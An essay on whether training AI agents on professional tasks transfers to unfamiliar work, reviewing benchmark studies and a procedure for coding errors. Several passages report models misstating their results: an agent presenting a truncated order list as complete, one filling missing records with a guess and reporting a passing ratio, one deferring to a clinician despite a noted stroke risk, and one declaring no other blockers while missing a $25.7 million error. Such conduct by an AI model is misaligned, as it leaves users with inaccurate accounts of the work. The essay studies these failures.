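The first two rows are weak evidence of transfer. The 150 test tasks were drawn at random from the same pool as the training tasks, and an expert would probably write almost the same manual for customer service at two online shops. Toolathlon is the most informative test, because its 108 tasks span 32 applications and include grading students' assignments and managing servers. After training, the model solved about seven more tasks per run. It also became more reliable, solving 19 tasks on all three runs, up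 from 10.

The model also took more turns on Toolathlon, 33.2 per task instead of 27.9, so it may have learned to check its work or simply to keep going. Mehta and colleagues write that the gains were broadest in categories of work structured like CoreCraft's, but readers cannot check this because the breakdown by category gives only the trained model's scores. The researchers credit the transfer to varied tasks, expert rubrics and realistic workflows, though they leave for future work a comparison with a model trained in a cruder environment.

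Mercor's experiment comes closer to testing a held-out profession. In *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set*, Robinson (2026) tested AC-Small, a version of GLM-4.7 that Mercor had trained on long tasks in law, consulting and corporate finance. After this training, the model's rate of matching or beating experts on GDPval rose from 55.0% to 62.7%. Its score rose 8.0 points to 34.6% on Toolathlon, and 5.7 points to 58.2% on the AI Productivity Index (APEX). Its scores on HLE and GPQA, two tests of academic knowledge, stayed flat.

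Medical scores improved the most of APEX's four fields, even though the training set contained no medical tasks. Scores in finance, which the training did cover, fell slightly. Practice on similar cases does not easily explain this pattern. Robinson's explanation is that the model had learned better working habits. In one medical task, both versions chose the right categories of test, but the original model left out some of the veins to scan and recommended a colonoscopy without mentioning biopsies. The trained version, AC-Small, included these details and received a perfect score.

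The details mattered clinically, so this is a real improvement. But Mercor wrote both the training tasks and APEX, and grades both with checklists. A model that learns to include more detail will score better whenever experts grade this way, even if its medical judgement is unchanged. An easy first check would be whether AC-Small's answers were longer, but Robinson does not report this.

The GDPval result also comes from a single run. If Robinson used the 220 public tasks and the two scores were independent, the margin of error on the 7.7-point gain would be about 9 points. The true margin is probably narrower because both versions attempted the same tasks, but the gain could still be due to chance. The other two results are firmer, with three runs on Toolathlon and eight per task on APEX.

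### Synthetic professional tasks

Expert-written tasks are expensive, and two papers from September 2026 describe ways to generate tasks automatically. Both report large gains on professional tests, so it matters how closely the synthetic tasks resemble those tests.

In *WorkGenesis*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated tasks for 65 occupations from O\*NET, an American jobs database. For each task, a language model searched the web for real documents, invented accompanying files, and wrote a request and a rubric. An agent then attempted the task, and the system repaired any contradictions that the attempt exposed. One task asks a mechanical engineer to compare three guards for a steel-forming machine, using 12 files, and to return a workbook with five sheets. GDPval tasks have the same format.

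Fine-tuning a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on 20,000 recorded solutions by the much larger GLM-5.2 improved its scores on three benchmarks. Its Elo rating on Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval rose from 1053 to 1352, which under the conventional formula means the trained model should beat the original in about 85% of comparisons. Its pass rate on APEX-Agents, Mercor's test of long office tasks, rose from 13.4% to 25.2%. Its score on the main part of JobBench, a test of work that people want to delegate, rose from 15.0 to 25.2.

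The training tasks resemble the tests. APEX-Agents consists of work by corporate lawyers, management consultants and investment bankers, and the 65 training occupations include lawyers, management analysts and financial analysts. The list also appears to overlap heavily with GDPval's 44 occupations, including concierges and private detectives. Zhu and colleagues stopped their tasks from reusing one another's source files, but that safeguard does not check for overlap with the tests. The results are therefore stronger evidence that synthetic tasks can provide cheap coverage than that the model can do a job it has not practised.

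Much of the gain may also come from imitating a stronger model. On the three tests, the small model closed between 54% and 72% of the gap between its original score and GLM-5.2's. GLM-5.2 had also produced its solutions in Stirrup, the harness used for the tests, so both the software and the work were familiar to the small model.

In *SkillGym*, Ge, Shao and colleagues (2026) generated 2,756 tasks from "skills", written instructions that people publish to teach agents a procedure. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,364 successful attempts by four other models. Their tasks look less like GDPval's than like those in Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line. One business task, for example, is to repair the software that sends payment updates to a dashboard. A program checks the results. It can check for certain sections or a working service, but it does not judge the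 quality of the work.

The team tested the model in two harnesses for coding agents, Codex and Claude Code.

| Test | Codex, before and after | Claude Code, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2, Elo | 942, then 979 | 974, then 1173 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, % | 10.1, then 46.1 | 39.3, then 58.4 |
| SkillsBench without skills, % | 0.7, then 21.1 | 12.1, then 26.8 |

Before training, the model passed 39.3% of Terminal-Bench tasks in Claude Code but only 10.1% in Codex. It could evidently do many of the tasks it failed in Codex, so much of its 36-point gain there after training probably came from learning to use the harness. The Codex comparison also changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the harness gives the model. The training attempts came from the same two harnesses, so a third harness would have been a better test of whether the skill carries over.

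The choice of teacher mattered too. The model gained 238 Elo points on GDPval in Claude Code when it learned only from GLM-5.2, and 132 when it learned only from DeepSeek V4 Pro. Both teachers had worked on the same collection of tasks, though they did not succeed on all the same ones. If the tasks alone produced the transfer, the choice of teacher should make less difference than this. Ge and colleagues report no check for overlap between their training tasks and the tests, which matters most for SkillsBench because its tasks also come with written skills.

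### Transfer between unlike environments

Other researchers have tested transfer between environments with less in common, and their results are more mixed. Xi and colleagues at Fudan University, the delivery company Meituan and Shanghai AI Laboratory trained two small Qwen models by reinforcement learning in one environment at a time. The five environments were a shopping website (WebShop), questions answered with search results (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft), household chores (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). They then tested each trained model in all five, with eight attempts per task. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points.

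| Trained on | 3B model, same environment | 3B model, other four | 7B model, same environment | 7B model, other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, training raised the 7B model's score by 41 points in the environment it practised in and by 3 points in the others. The score fell in 12 of the 40 pairings of a trained model with an unfamiliar environment. The effect on one model did not always predict the effect on another. Training in BabyAI cut the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6% to 10.3% but raised the 3B model's from 15.3% to 28.4%.

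Models easily transferred what they had learned to other tasks in the same environment. When the 7B model trained only on WebShop's easier tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%. It had already learned to use the shop's pages and commands, which were the same in both sets of tasks. A tester who classed the harder tasks as unseen would therefore report a 60-point gain on unseen tasks, even though the model had trained in the same environment.

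Xi and colleagues also trained models in several environments, one after another or mixed together, and found better overall results with little forgetting. That is encouraging for a company that wants one model to do several jobs, but the results don't show how well a model would do in an environment it wasn't trained in.

More discouragingly, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in preliminary experiments for *Paying Less Generalization Tax* that scores in unpractised environments fell as training raised the score in the practised one. They therefore looked for ways to limit this decline. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in WebShop, ALFWorld, ScienceWorld or Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

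Realism did not predict transfer. Training on Sokoban, an abstract grid, helped more in ScienceWorld than training on ALFWorld did, even though ALFWorld and ScienceWorld both involve moving between rooms and handling objects. Liu and colleagues found that models transferred better from environments that present more information at each step and require harder planning. These results weaken Surge AI's explanation that realism helped its model to transfer, but four environments are too few to establish what does help.

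Their follow-up experiment is stronger evidence because it changed only one thing. They added irrelevant details to what the agent saw during training, so it had to pick out what mattered, and its performance in other environments consistently improved. The equivalent in a customs environment would be adding unrelated emails and outdated notices to the training files. This is easy to try, though nobody has shown that it works for professional tasks.

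In the same experiment, the researchers gave one version of the model worked examples from three of the environments before reinforcement learning. Its performance in those three then stayed stable while it trained in other environments, but it dropped significantly in environments the examples had not covered. The stable scores measure how well the model retained earlier learning, because those three environments were no longer held out. Broad preparation could therefore make a model look robust on every familiar test while it gets worse at other work.

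*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by contrast, reports that training a model in one domain improved its scores in others. The model is a world model, which predicts how a computer environment will respond to an agent's action. Reinforcement learning on data from command-line terminals raised its terminal score from 32.8 to 47.0. The same training also raised its scores by 11.5 points in software engineering, 11.8 in web search and 5.0 in calls to external tools. The paper attributes this transfer to general knowledge of how environments behave, such as how one error leads to another.

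A simpler explanation is that the model learned what the prediction task required. The starting model had not been trained specifically as a world model, and the gains in the other domains appeared within the first ten training steps, which is perhaps enough to learn how to answer but very little time to learn how software environments work. In any case, predicting what a search engine will return is a different skill from doing the research.

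Earlier exposure may explain part of the transfer that does occur. According to *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of RL environments, training transfers well in mathematics, coding and science because pretraining data contains so much of them. Abstract logic, which is less common in that data, benefits very little. If this explanation is right, training on contracts should help more with leases, which are common online, than with a seed bank's loan rules. The study also reports that training on harder problems can reduce accuracy on simpler, closely related ones.

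The choice of score can exaggerate what a model has learned. In *GOAT*, Min, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained models to use software tools, with synthetic examples made from the tools' documentation. On tasks that combined different tools, a small Llama model improved from 9.7% to 59.4% at selecting the expected functions, but the share of requests it completed rose only from 7.2% to 12.3%. The training mostly taught it which functions to call. GPT-4.1, without this training, selected the expected functions only 22.7% of the time but completed 27.4% of the requests. These results come from single runs, and Min and colleagues acknowledge that generalisation to unseen scenarios "remains limited".

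### ARC-AGI-3 from March to September

These academic experiments mostly used small models, so they can't show how the strongest models handle unfamiliar tasks. ARC-AGI-3 provides some evidence because it tests models on private games without instructions, but the games aren't professional work. ARC Prize published these scores on the semi-private games in 2026.

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
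| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9% |

The last two scores came out on the same day, so the difference between them does not show progress over time. The second harness uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its working context. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the score to compare with those of other models. The extra 37 points still matter to a customer, who can choose the better harness, but they measure the model and OpenAI's software together.

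By September, frontier models could learn simple games that people could solve without instructions. In March, it was still reasonable to claim that they could not. The March scores are no longer good evidence that current models cannot explore an unfamiliar environment or work out its rules.

In March, ARC Prize made the broader claim that models can automate any field where they have enough background knowledge and can check answers exactly. That claim is harder to test this way. A game has an exact check, since the player either completes the level or doesn't. OpenAI may have trained GPT-6 Astra on similar games, so the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% could reflect better general learning, more practice at games, or both.

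Professional work also gives less feedback than the games do. A player who misunderstands a rule soon finds that a move has no effect, but a clerk who overlooks the new ruling on gift sets can complete the form without any sign of a mistake. The games require no specialist knowledge, whereas handling a customs file may require knowing what a heat exchanger is. Success at unfamiliar games doesn't guarantee reliable office work, since GPT-6 Astra fully satisfied the rubric on only a third of the tasks in GDP.pdf.

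### How much of the gain is transfer

The commercial and academic results are closer than they look, and both are consistent with modest transfer, though points on different benchmarks are not strictly comparable. On tests outside the training environment, Surge AI's main gains were 4.5 to 7.4 points and Mercor's were 5.7 to 8.0, compared with an average of about 3 for Xi and colleagues. The results differ more within the training environment, where CoreCraft's training added 11 points and the small Qwen models gained 41 to 51 on average.

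Model size could explain some of the remaining difference. GLM 4.6 has 357 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as the larger of Xi and colleagues' models, and may have had more general ability to build on. Its tests were also closer to its training, since CoreCraft, Toolathlon and BFCL all require a model to call tools, whereas a household simulation and a shopping site share few commands. Nobody has run the same large model through both kinds of experiment, so we can't separate these explanations.

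Contamination is less obviously a problem here than on an ordinary leaderboard. If GLM-4.7 had memorised some GDPval tasks, both the original model and AC-Small would benefit, and most of the advantage would cancel out. But extra training could still help a model use material it had absorbed earlier. The synthetic datasets could also introduce contamination, because GLM-5.2, GPT-5.4 and the other teachers came out after OpenAI had published GDPval's tasks. If a teacher had trained on those tasks or similar ones, its recorded solutions could pass some of what it learned on to the student.

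The biggest gap in the commercial studies is the lack of a control group. Suppose a model passes 20% of customs valuation files before training and 27% after training on classification and leases. If a copy of the model, serving as an active control, passed 25% after the same amount of training on mathematics, five of the seven points would have come from training in general and two from professional work. Gobet and Sala's analysis of far transfer showed that active control groups matter in research on people for the same reason.

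For agents, a useful second control would be another copy of the model trained on trivial tasks with the same tools and harness, such as copying a number from an invoice into a form. If professional training produced a larger gain, familiarity with the software would be a less likely explanation for the difference. Researchers would also need to train each version several times with different random seeds to see whether the improvement is similar each time. Both companies ran Toolathlon three times, but that only measures how consistent one trained model is.

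Surge AI and Mercor also have a commercial reason to publish successful experiments, because they sell the kind of data that their studies recommend. Customers cannot know how many other training runs the companies tried. This doesn't justify dismissing the results, and Mercor did publish the small fall in finance. A stronger study would announce the held-out families, controls and scoring rule before training, and let someone else run the final test.

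Even with those controls, a higher score could come from better habits, such as keeping details, checking results and not giving up. These habits count as transfer if the model learned them from other families, and an employer would value them. But a more careful model could still apply the old rule to the gift set. None of these professional tests reports separate scores for steps where the practised procedure gives the wrong answer, so their results don't show whether training made the models better at noticing that a procedure no longer applies.

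## Reading the errors on novel steps

A clerk who classifies the tea set as ceramic tableware may have missed the new ruling, read it but applied the old rule, or worked out the frother's code and then copied the wrong line of the tariff. All three errors get the same score, so a tester has to read the attempt to find out which one happened. This is often easier with a model than with a person, because the harness can record every file the model opened and every calculation it ran.

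### Slips, mistakes and practised methods

Most of the vocabulary for such errors comes from research on human performance and accidents. In 1983 the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen distinguished three levels at which people control their work. At the skill-based level, a person performs a practised action, such as typing a code into a form, with little attention. At the rule-based level, a person recognises a type of situation and applies a stored rule, as the clerk does when giving a set the code of its main item. At the knowledge-based level, no stored rule fits, so the person has to reason from an understanding of the problem. Unlike ordinary files, a novel step requires some work at this third level.

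The British psychologist James Reason built on these levels in *Human Error* (1990). He called an error a slip if the plan was right but the action went wrong, as when a clerk swaps two digits of the correct code. He called it a mistake if the person carried out the plan as intended but the plan didn't fit the situation. The clerk who chooses ceramic tableware out of habit makes a rule-based mistake by applying a rule that worked for years to a case it no longer covers. A clerk who studies the ruling but misjudges what counts as a powered device makes a knowledge-based mistake.

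In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins showed how practice can cause rule-based mistakes. He asked people to measure out water with three jars. In one problem the jars held 21, 127 and 3 units and the target was 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 once and 3 twice. After several problems with this solution, people got jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20. The practised method works, but filling the first jar and pouring off 3 is quicker. Most people who had practised used the long method, while those who hadn't usually saw the short one. When a practised method keeps people from seeing a better one, it is called the Einstellung effect.

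Another of Luchins's problems is closer to a novel step. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, the practised method gives 42, and only the short method works. Many people who had practised could not solve it, though they could see that 42 was wrong. The clerk with the gift set has no such sign of a mistake.

These terms describe people, and there is little reason to assume that a language model has the same levels of control. Someone classifying errors can still use the terms to describe what went wrong in an attempt.

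### Coding a failed attempt

Before attributing an error to the solver, the coder should confirm that the files were complete, the tools worked and the judge's verdict was right. The rest of the procedure has five steps.

1. Find the first wrong step, which is the earliest decision or action that the solver would have to undo to succeed.
2. Decide whether that step was novel. If the designer built it to be novel, the design notes settle the question. Otherwise the coder may have to write "unknown", because the answer depends on the model's training.
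3. Compare the solver's results on the twin task, in which the familiar procedure still works.
4. Record whether the solver noticed the novelty, looked for information, fell back on a familiar procedure, checked the result, flagged any doubt to the person who set the task, and recovered before handing in the work.
5. In a new session, show the solver the relevant document and ask what follows from it.

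The first wrong step matters because one error can produce many others. If a form has the wrong tariff code, the wrong duty and the wrong total, the clerk may have made only one mistake, in choosing the code. With a model, the coder can test this by restarting the attempt just before the suspected step and supplying the right decision. If the model now usually passes, the coder has probably found the cause. A rubric lists the faults in the finished work but doesn't show which came first.

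The patterns below favour different explanations for a failure on the gift-set file.

| Pattern | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| Fails the twin as well, and cannot say which code follows when shown the ruling | Missing knowledge |
| Passes the twin, but answers "ceramic tableware" on the changed file in nearly every run | Misapplied routine |
| States the ruling correctly, then hands in a code that contradicts it | Weak checking |
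| Gives different answers from run to run, on both files | Random variation |

A habit may produce the wrong code and a missing check may let it through, so both explanations can be true at once. To tell them apart, the designer can plant an ordinary error in the twin, such as an invoice total that doesn't add up. A model that misses both the wrong total and the ruling probably checks its work poorly in general. If it catches the total but misses the ruling, the novelty of the step is a better explanation.

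Repeated runs help identify random variation. Suppose a model passes the twin in all eight runs and the changed file in one of eight. If the change made no difference, a split this uneven in that direction would occur less than one time in a thousand. Five passes against four would be almost no evidence that the change mattered.

Another way to rule out missing knowledge is to alter only questions that the model has already answered correctly. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes doing this with MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. The filter is useful but can mislead, because some of the correct answers will have been lucky. A model with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly will fail about a fifth of the questions it got right the first time when asked them again unaltered. The tester should therefore ask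 the original questions again alongside the altered ones.

Models often seem to fail even when they have the necessary knowledge. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) reports that models appeared to have the relevant clinical facts but often applied crude rules, such as treating a larger numerical effect as proof that a treatment works. The paper attributes this to a structural limitation of language models, but errors by 2025 models are not enough evidence for that claim.

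### Failures on DAYJOB

Recent professional tests provide many failed attempts to study. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas et al., 2026) describes a Surge AI benchmark of 130 tasks, 50 in healthcare and 80 in finance. All the healthcare tasks and 50 of the finance tasks are public. The task writers estimated that a professional would need an average of 13.6 hours for a healthcare task and 16.6 for a finance task. The requests are short, as a colleague's would be, and average 49 words in healthcare, compared with 337 in GDPval. Most tasks come with at least ten files, some irrelevant and some out of date, so the solver has to work out what matters.

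The typical rubric has about 48 criteria in healthcare and 58 in finance, and a strict pass requires meeting all of them. Finley and colleagues ran 30 model configurations five times on each task.

| Configuration | Healthcare, strict pass | Finance, strict pass | Healthcare, 90% of criteria | Finance, 90% of criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 24.7% | 23.9% | 62.4% | 58.3% |
| Median of the 30 | 0.6% | 2.5% | 6.4% | 10.4% |

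GPT-6 Astra came second, with strict pass rates of 11.6% in healthcare and 21.5% in finance. Finley and colleagues report no pass rate for professionals, so nobody knows how many would satisfy every criterion. The judge was Claude Opus 4.8, from the same developer as the winner, and its verdicts were not compared with those of human experts.

The relaxed scores suggest that the missed criteria cluster in certain attempts. If Claude Opus 5.5 had the same independent chance of meeting each of 48 healthcare criteria, a strict pass rate of 24.7% would imply a 97% chance per criterion. It would then meet at least 90% of the criteria in about 99% of attempts, but it did so in only 62.4%. Some tasks are probably much harder than others, and one wrong fact can also lead to errors in everything that depends on it.

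An answer can also reach the 90% threshold despite a decisive error, because every criterion counts equally. In one task, a firm is about to send a new client the first reports on its fund, and a colleague asks whether anything should stop them from going out. Someone has typed ten share prices into the system from screenshots. One share, Nerovexa, is priced in South African cents, which the screen marks as "ZAr", but the typed table gives the currency as "ZAR", meaning rand. As a result, a position worth about $260,000 appears as $26 million.

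GPT-5.6 Sol found two smaller pricing errors, with a net effect of $132,000, and recommended holding the reports. It missed the $25.7 million overstatement and wrote, "No other release blocker was identified." A coder might record the attempt like this.

| Question | Code | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First wrong step | Accepted the Nerovexa price | The other two pricing errors were found |
| Novel? | Unknown | No information about the model's training |
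| Twin task | None | A pack with the share quoted in rand would serve |
| Noticed the difference in currency? | No sign of it | The memo does not question the price |
| Looked for information? | Partly | It compared prices with the firm's rules on sources |
| Fell back on a familiar procedure? | Probably | It applied those rules but did not question the unit |
| Checked the result? | Not adequately | The position was 100 times too large |
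| Flagged doubt? | Not about this price | It reported no other obstacle |
| Recovered? | No | The overstatement remained |

The coded attempt suggests weak checking but doesn't rule out missing knowledge. The model may not have known what "ZAr" means, or may have misread a small letter in a screenshot. Asking it in a new session to explain the abbreviation, and then to read it from the image, would help settle this. The step was probably not very novel, since London shares are commonly quoted in pence and a model is likely to have read about such conventions.

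In one healthcare task, an urgent-care clinician asks for a reading of a patient's lab results before sending the patient home on the steroid prednisone. The clinician calls the case "textbook Bell's Palsy", a usually temporary weakness of the face. The chart mentions slightly slurred speech and neck pain after lifting furniture, but it doesn't record whether the patient could move the forehead or close the eyelids. The rubric requires the solver to challenge the diagnosis and send the patient to a hospital that can treat strokes, because the cause could be a torn artery in the neck.

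GPT-5.6 Sol found the discharge reasonable. Its recorded reasoning mentioned that facial weakness with neck pain could have a vascular cause, then continued, "I shouldn't question the diagnosis unless necessary." The error is therefore unlikely to come from missing knowledge. The model seems to have deferred to the clinician. A twin case could test this by using the same chart with a request that did not name a diagnosis. If the model then raised the possibility of a stroke, the wording of the original request probably caused the error. A Grok model recommended holding the discharge when given the original request.

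In another case, Grok 4.6 collected the signs of a rare skin disease, pyoderma gangrenosum, and still recommended surgery that could make it worse. The model may have lacked the knowledge to link those signs to the disease, so the coder would need to ask it separately which diseases fit them.

Other failures began with a wrong number. Qwen 3.8 Max counted electronic payments as printed checks and used 2,838 checks for 2025 when the true number was 138. It recommended outsourcing the work, although at the true volume that would cost more than doing it in-house. Grok 4.6 advised a furniture retailer to borrow for a new store, using forecasts that added customers' returns to sales instead of subtracting them. With returns subtracted, the loan would have broken the retailer's agreement with its lender. Both analyses followed sensibly from their inputs, and the first wrong step in each was accepting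 a figure that the files contradicted.

These cases show where attempts went wrong, and the Bell's palsy case gives some idea of why. They can't show that models fail because a step is novel, since nobody has shown that the tasks were absent from training, and none of the tasks has a twin. Surge AI also chose the cases, and none of the failures it describes comes from Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model in the two cases described at greatest length, passed only 1.6% of healthcare attempts and 5.5% of finance attempts.

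### Errors without a warning

In several of these cases, the model had no sign that its figures were wrong. Mehta and colleagues describe a simpler example from CoreCraft, Surge AI's simulated computer-parts shop. GPT-5.2 had to find every November order for a product, but it set the search tool to return at most ten results. It received exactly ten, going back only to 18 November, and reported them as the complete list.

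A careful worker would suspect that a list which stops exactly at the limit is incomplete. But we can't tell from the failure whether the model had met such limits in training. A twin task with seven matching orders would show whether it can use the tool. Adding "more results available" to the tool's output would then show whether it can fetch the rest. If the model passes both versions and still fails the original, the problem is that it doesn't notice the list is incomplete.

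Two other CoreCraft failures look more like misapplied routines. When a customer had a problem with a monitor, GPT-5.2 searched the help articles for general advice instead of looking up the customer's order and searching for that product. Claude Opus 4.6 priced a computer by adding up its parts and never checked whether the shop sold the same machine ready-built for less. Mehta and colleagues say that a human agent would routinely make these checks, which is plausible, but they report no test of human agents. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

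*OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of announced and silent faults on AI agents. It tested agents on 382 tasks from 100 work scenarios, including customs processing and emergency triage. A language model simulated each workplace's software, including its replies to the agent's requests. For nine of the agents, the researchers also added faults. An announced fault was an error message, such as a timeout. A silent fault was a reply that looked normal but had missing fields, out-of-date values or only the first one or two items of a list. By default, each task had two faults, each lasting for two requests, and an agent that kept asking would eventually get the correct data.

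On average, the agents completed 67.5% of tasks when there were no faults, 62.6% with announced faults and 53.4% with silent ones. Silent faults lowered the completion rate by about 14 points, compared with 5 for announced ones. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 71.5% to 68.1% with announced faults and to 53.9% with silent ones. Because the number and length of the faults were the same, most of the difference probably comes from the lack of an error message. This is discouraging for novel steps, since a new ruling in a folder doesn't produce an error message either.

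In one OccuBench task, an agent noticed that data was missing but still reached the wrong answer. The task was to judge whether a building with 15 flats earned at least 1.20 times its loan payments. Because of a silent fault, the agents first received records for only two flats. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed, requested the records again, received all 15, and correctly calculated a ratio of 1.19, which fails. Kimi K2.5 also asked again but got the same two records. It assumed that the other 13 flats were like those two and calculated 1.72, which passes.

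Luck played a part in what Hu and colleagues treat as a difference between the two models. Claude made its second request after the fault had ended, while Kimi made its second request when the fault was still active. Kimi had noticed the gap and looked for the data, so its first wrong step was to treat a guess as an adequate substitute. It could have tried a third time or said that the data were incomplete.

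OccuBench also shows why a coder has to check the test for faults before attributing an error to the agent. Eight agents completed an average of 67.9% of tasks when Gemini 3 Flash simulated the workplaces, but only 29.3% when GPT-5.2 did. In one task, GPT-5.2 left the only suitable specialist off a staff list, and Claude Opus 4.6 failed because it assigned the case to the one person listed. A coder who read only the agent's decisions would have recorded the simulator's mistake as the agent's.

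### When the familiar medical answer is wrong

Studies in medicine come closer to isolating a practised answer, because they alter cases so that the practised answer is no longer correct. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice in 68 of them. The table gives the percentage of those 68 that each model answered correctly.

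| Model | Original | Altered | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6 | 83.8 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6 | 79.4 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2 | 61.8 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6 | 58.8 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 48.5 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9 | 42.6 | 38.2 |

The altered version is harder than the original, so a model that reasons through the question could still do worse on it, although Bedi and colleagues argue that it should do equally well on both. A solver can answer the original by recognising the right answer, but has to reject every other option in the altered version. Doctors would probably lose some points too, but the study did not test any. A better control would replace a wrong option with "None of the other answers", which changes the format but keeps the correct answer. Scores fell least for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the only two reasoning models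 in the group, so extra reasoning may help, though two models is a small sample.

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) tested doctors as well as language models, using 100 questions, called mARC-QA, written to provoke the Einstellung effect. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which usually suggests a brain bleed, but the patient was born without a brain. Others put a lab value just past the usual threshold for treatment, then give a reason why the threshold doesn't apply. About half of the 100 questions include seeking more information as an answer option.

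A majority of three physicians had to consider each question reasonable for a new medical graduate, which was meant to limit errors caused by missing knowledge. Five physicians averaged 66%, while the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%. Some gaps in knowledge still affected the results. In a question about an amputated limb, o1's answer included the claim that special cuffs can measure blood pressure on the forehead. No such cuffs exist, so a factual mistake contributed to the error, perhaps along with the habit of repeating a doubtful measurement.

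There were 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, and DeepSeek-R1 answered nine of them correctly in at least 11 of 15 runs. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the models, because Kim and colleagues designed the questions around the models' expected weaknesses.

By January 2026, strong reasoning models had matched the physicians on mARC. On the questions that physicians most often missed, the five best models answered correctly with high confidence 55% to 70% of the time. The questions are public, so some of this improvement could come from coverage in the training data. Even so, the 2025 results are no longer good evidence that leading models are more prone to the Einstellung effect than physicians are.

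Neither of these studies used full twins of realistic cases. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, built 5,383 pairs. Each has a control case and an altered case that keeps most of the patient's story but replaces the evidence that distinguishes one disease from another, so that the correct diagnosis changes. Their main measure, the bias trap rate, is

trap rate = altered cases given the control's diagnosis / controls diagnosed correctly,

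counting only pairs in which the model got the control right. The pairs resemble the changed and twin files for the gift set.

GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3% of the controls correctly. On the altered versions of those cases, it repeated the control's diagnosis 52% of the time, gave the new correct diagnosis 29% of the time and named some other disease 19% of the time. Most of its errors were therefore the familiar diagnosis, as expected if it was misapplying a routine.

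But a model that could not tell the two diseases apart would produce about the same trap rate. Chen and colleagues chose cases in which both diseases had almost the same estimated probability. A model that guessed at random between them would get half the controls right, then repeat the old diagnosis on half of the altered cases. GPT-5's 54% and 52% are close to those figures. It would help to measure the reverse error too, which is how often a model that gets the altered case right gives the new diagnosis on the control. If habit is the cause, the model should err more often towards the more typical diagnosis, whereas guessing would produce equal error rates in both directions.

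Some evidence counts against the coin-toss explanation. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the new diagnosis as correct. These models could therefore often recognise an answer that they failed to produce, although agreeing with a suggested diagnosis is easier than finding one. Physicians approved 96.1% of a sample of the pairs, but Chen and colleagues report no scores for physicians on the diagnoses themselves.

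### Stated reasoning and agreement between coders

Chen and colleagues also classified GPT-5's errors. They call more than 35% of them "blindness", meaning that the model's reasoning left out the decisive symptom. In the others, the model mentioned the symptom but either analysed it too little or explained it away. These categories usefully describe what the model wrote, but a model can be influenced by something it never mentions, or mention a symptom that has no effect on its answer.

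In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed how much a model's explanation can differ from the cause of its answer. They arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified the choice with plausible arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern. Those models are old, but the result is a good reason not to treat a written explanation as a record of what caused the answer.

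People's explanations can be wrong too. Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet gave strong chess players a position with a familiar way to force checkmate and a shorter, less familiar one. Players who had found the familiar solution said they were looking for a better one, but eye-tracking showed that they kept looking at the squares in the solution they already had.

Coders should therefore start with what the solver did. The log records whether a model opened the folder of notices, which is better evidence than its claim that "I considered all recent rulings". The coder can test a stated reason by changing the file. If GPT-5.6 Sol approved the discharge out of deference to the clinician, removing the diagnosis from the request should change its advice. If the advice stays the same, the stated reason was probably not the main cause.

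Even with a good log, two coders may disagree about whether a solver "noticed" a new rule. At least two people should code each attempt independently, following written definitions with examples, before they discuss their differences. Where possible, they should not know which model or person produced it. They should then report their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

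κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two coders judge whether the solver noticed the new ruling. They agree on 90% of attempts, and each answers "no" 90% of the time. They would agree on 82% by chance alone (0.9² + 0.1²), so kappa is only 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. The physicians who checked the MedEinst pairs reached 0.79 on a version of kappa for several raters, but they were judging whether cases were sound, which is easier than judging what a solver noticed. Reports should give agreement separately for each question, because coders will probably agree more about whether a solver opened a file than about whether it recognised a problem. If coders still disagree about an attempt after revising the definitions, it is better to code it "unclear" than to take a majority vote.

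## Measuring whether a model's errors differ from an expert's

According to an article from the United Nations University, people's mistakes cluster at the edge of their knowledge and are accompanied by hesitation, while a model's mistakes appear at random across all subjects and are made with unwavering confidence. This popular view combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false, so testing it requires four questions, each with its own measure.

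| Question | Measure | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Do the model and the expert fail on the same items? | Error consistency | One attempt each at every item |
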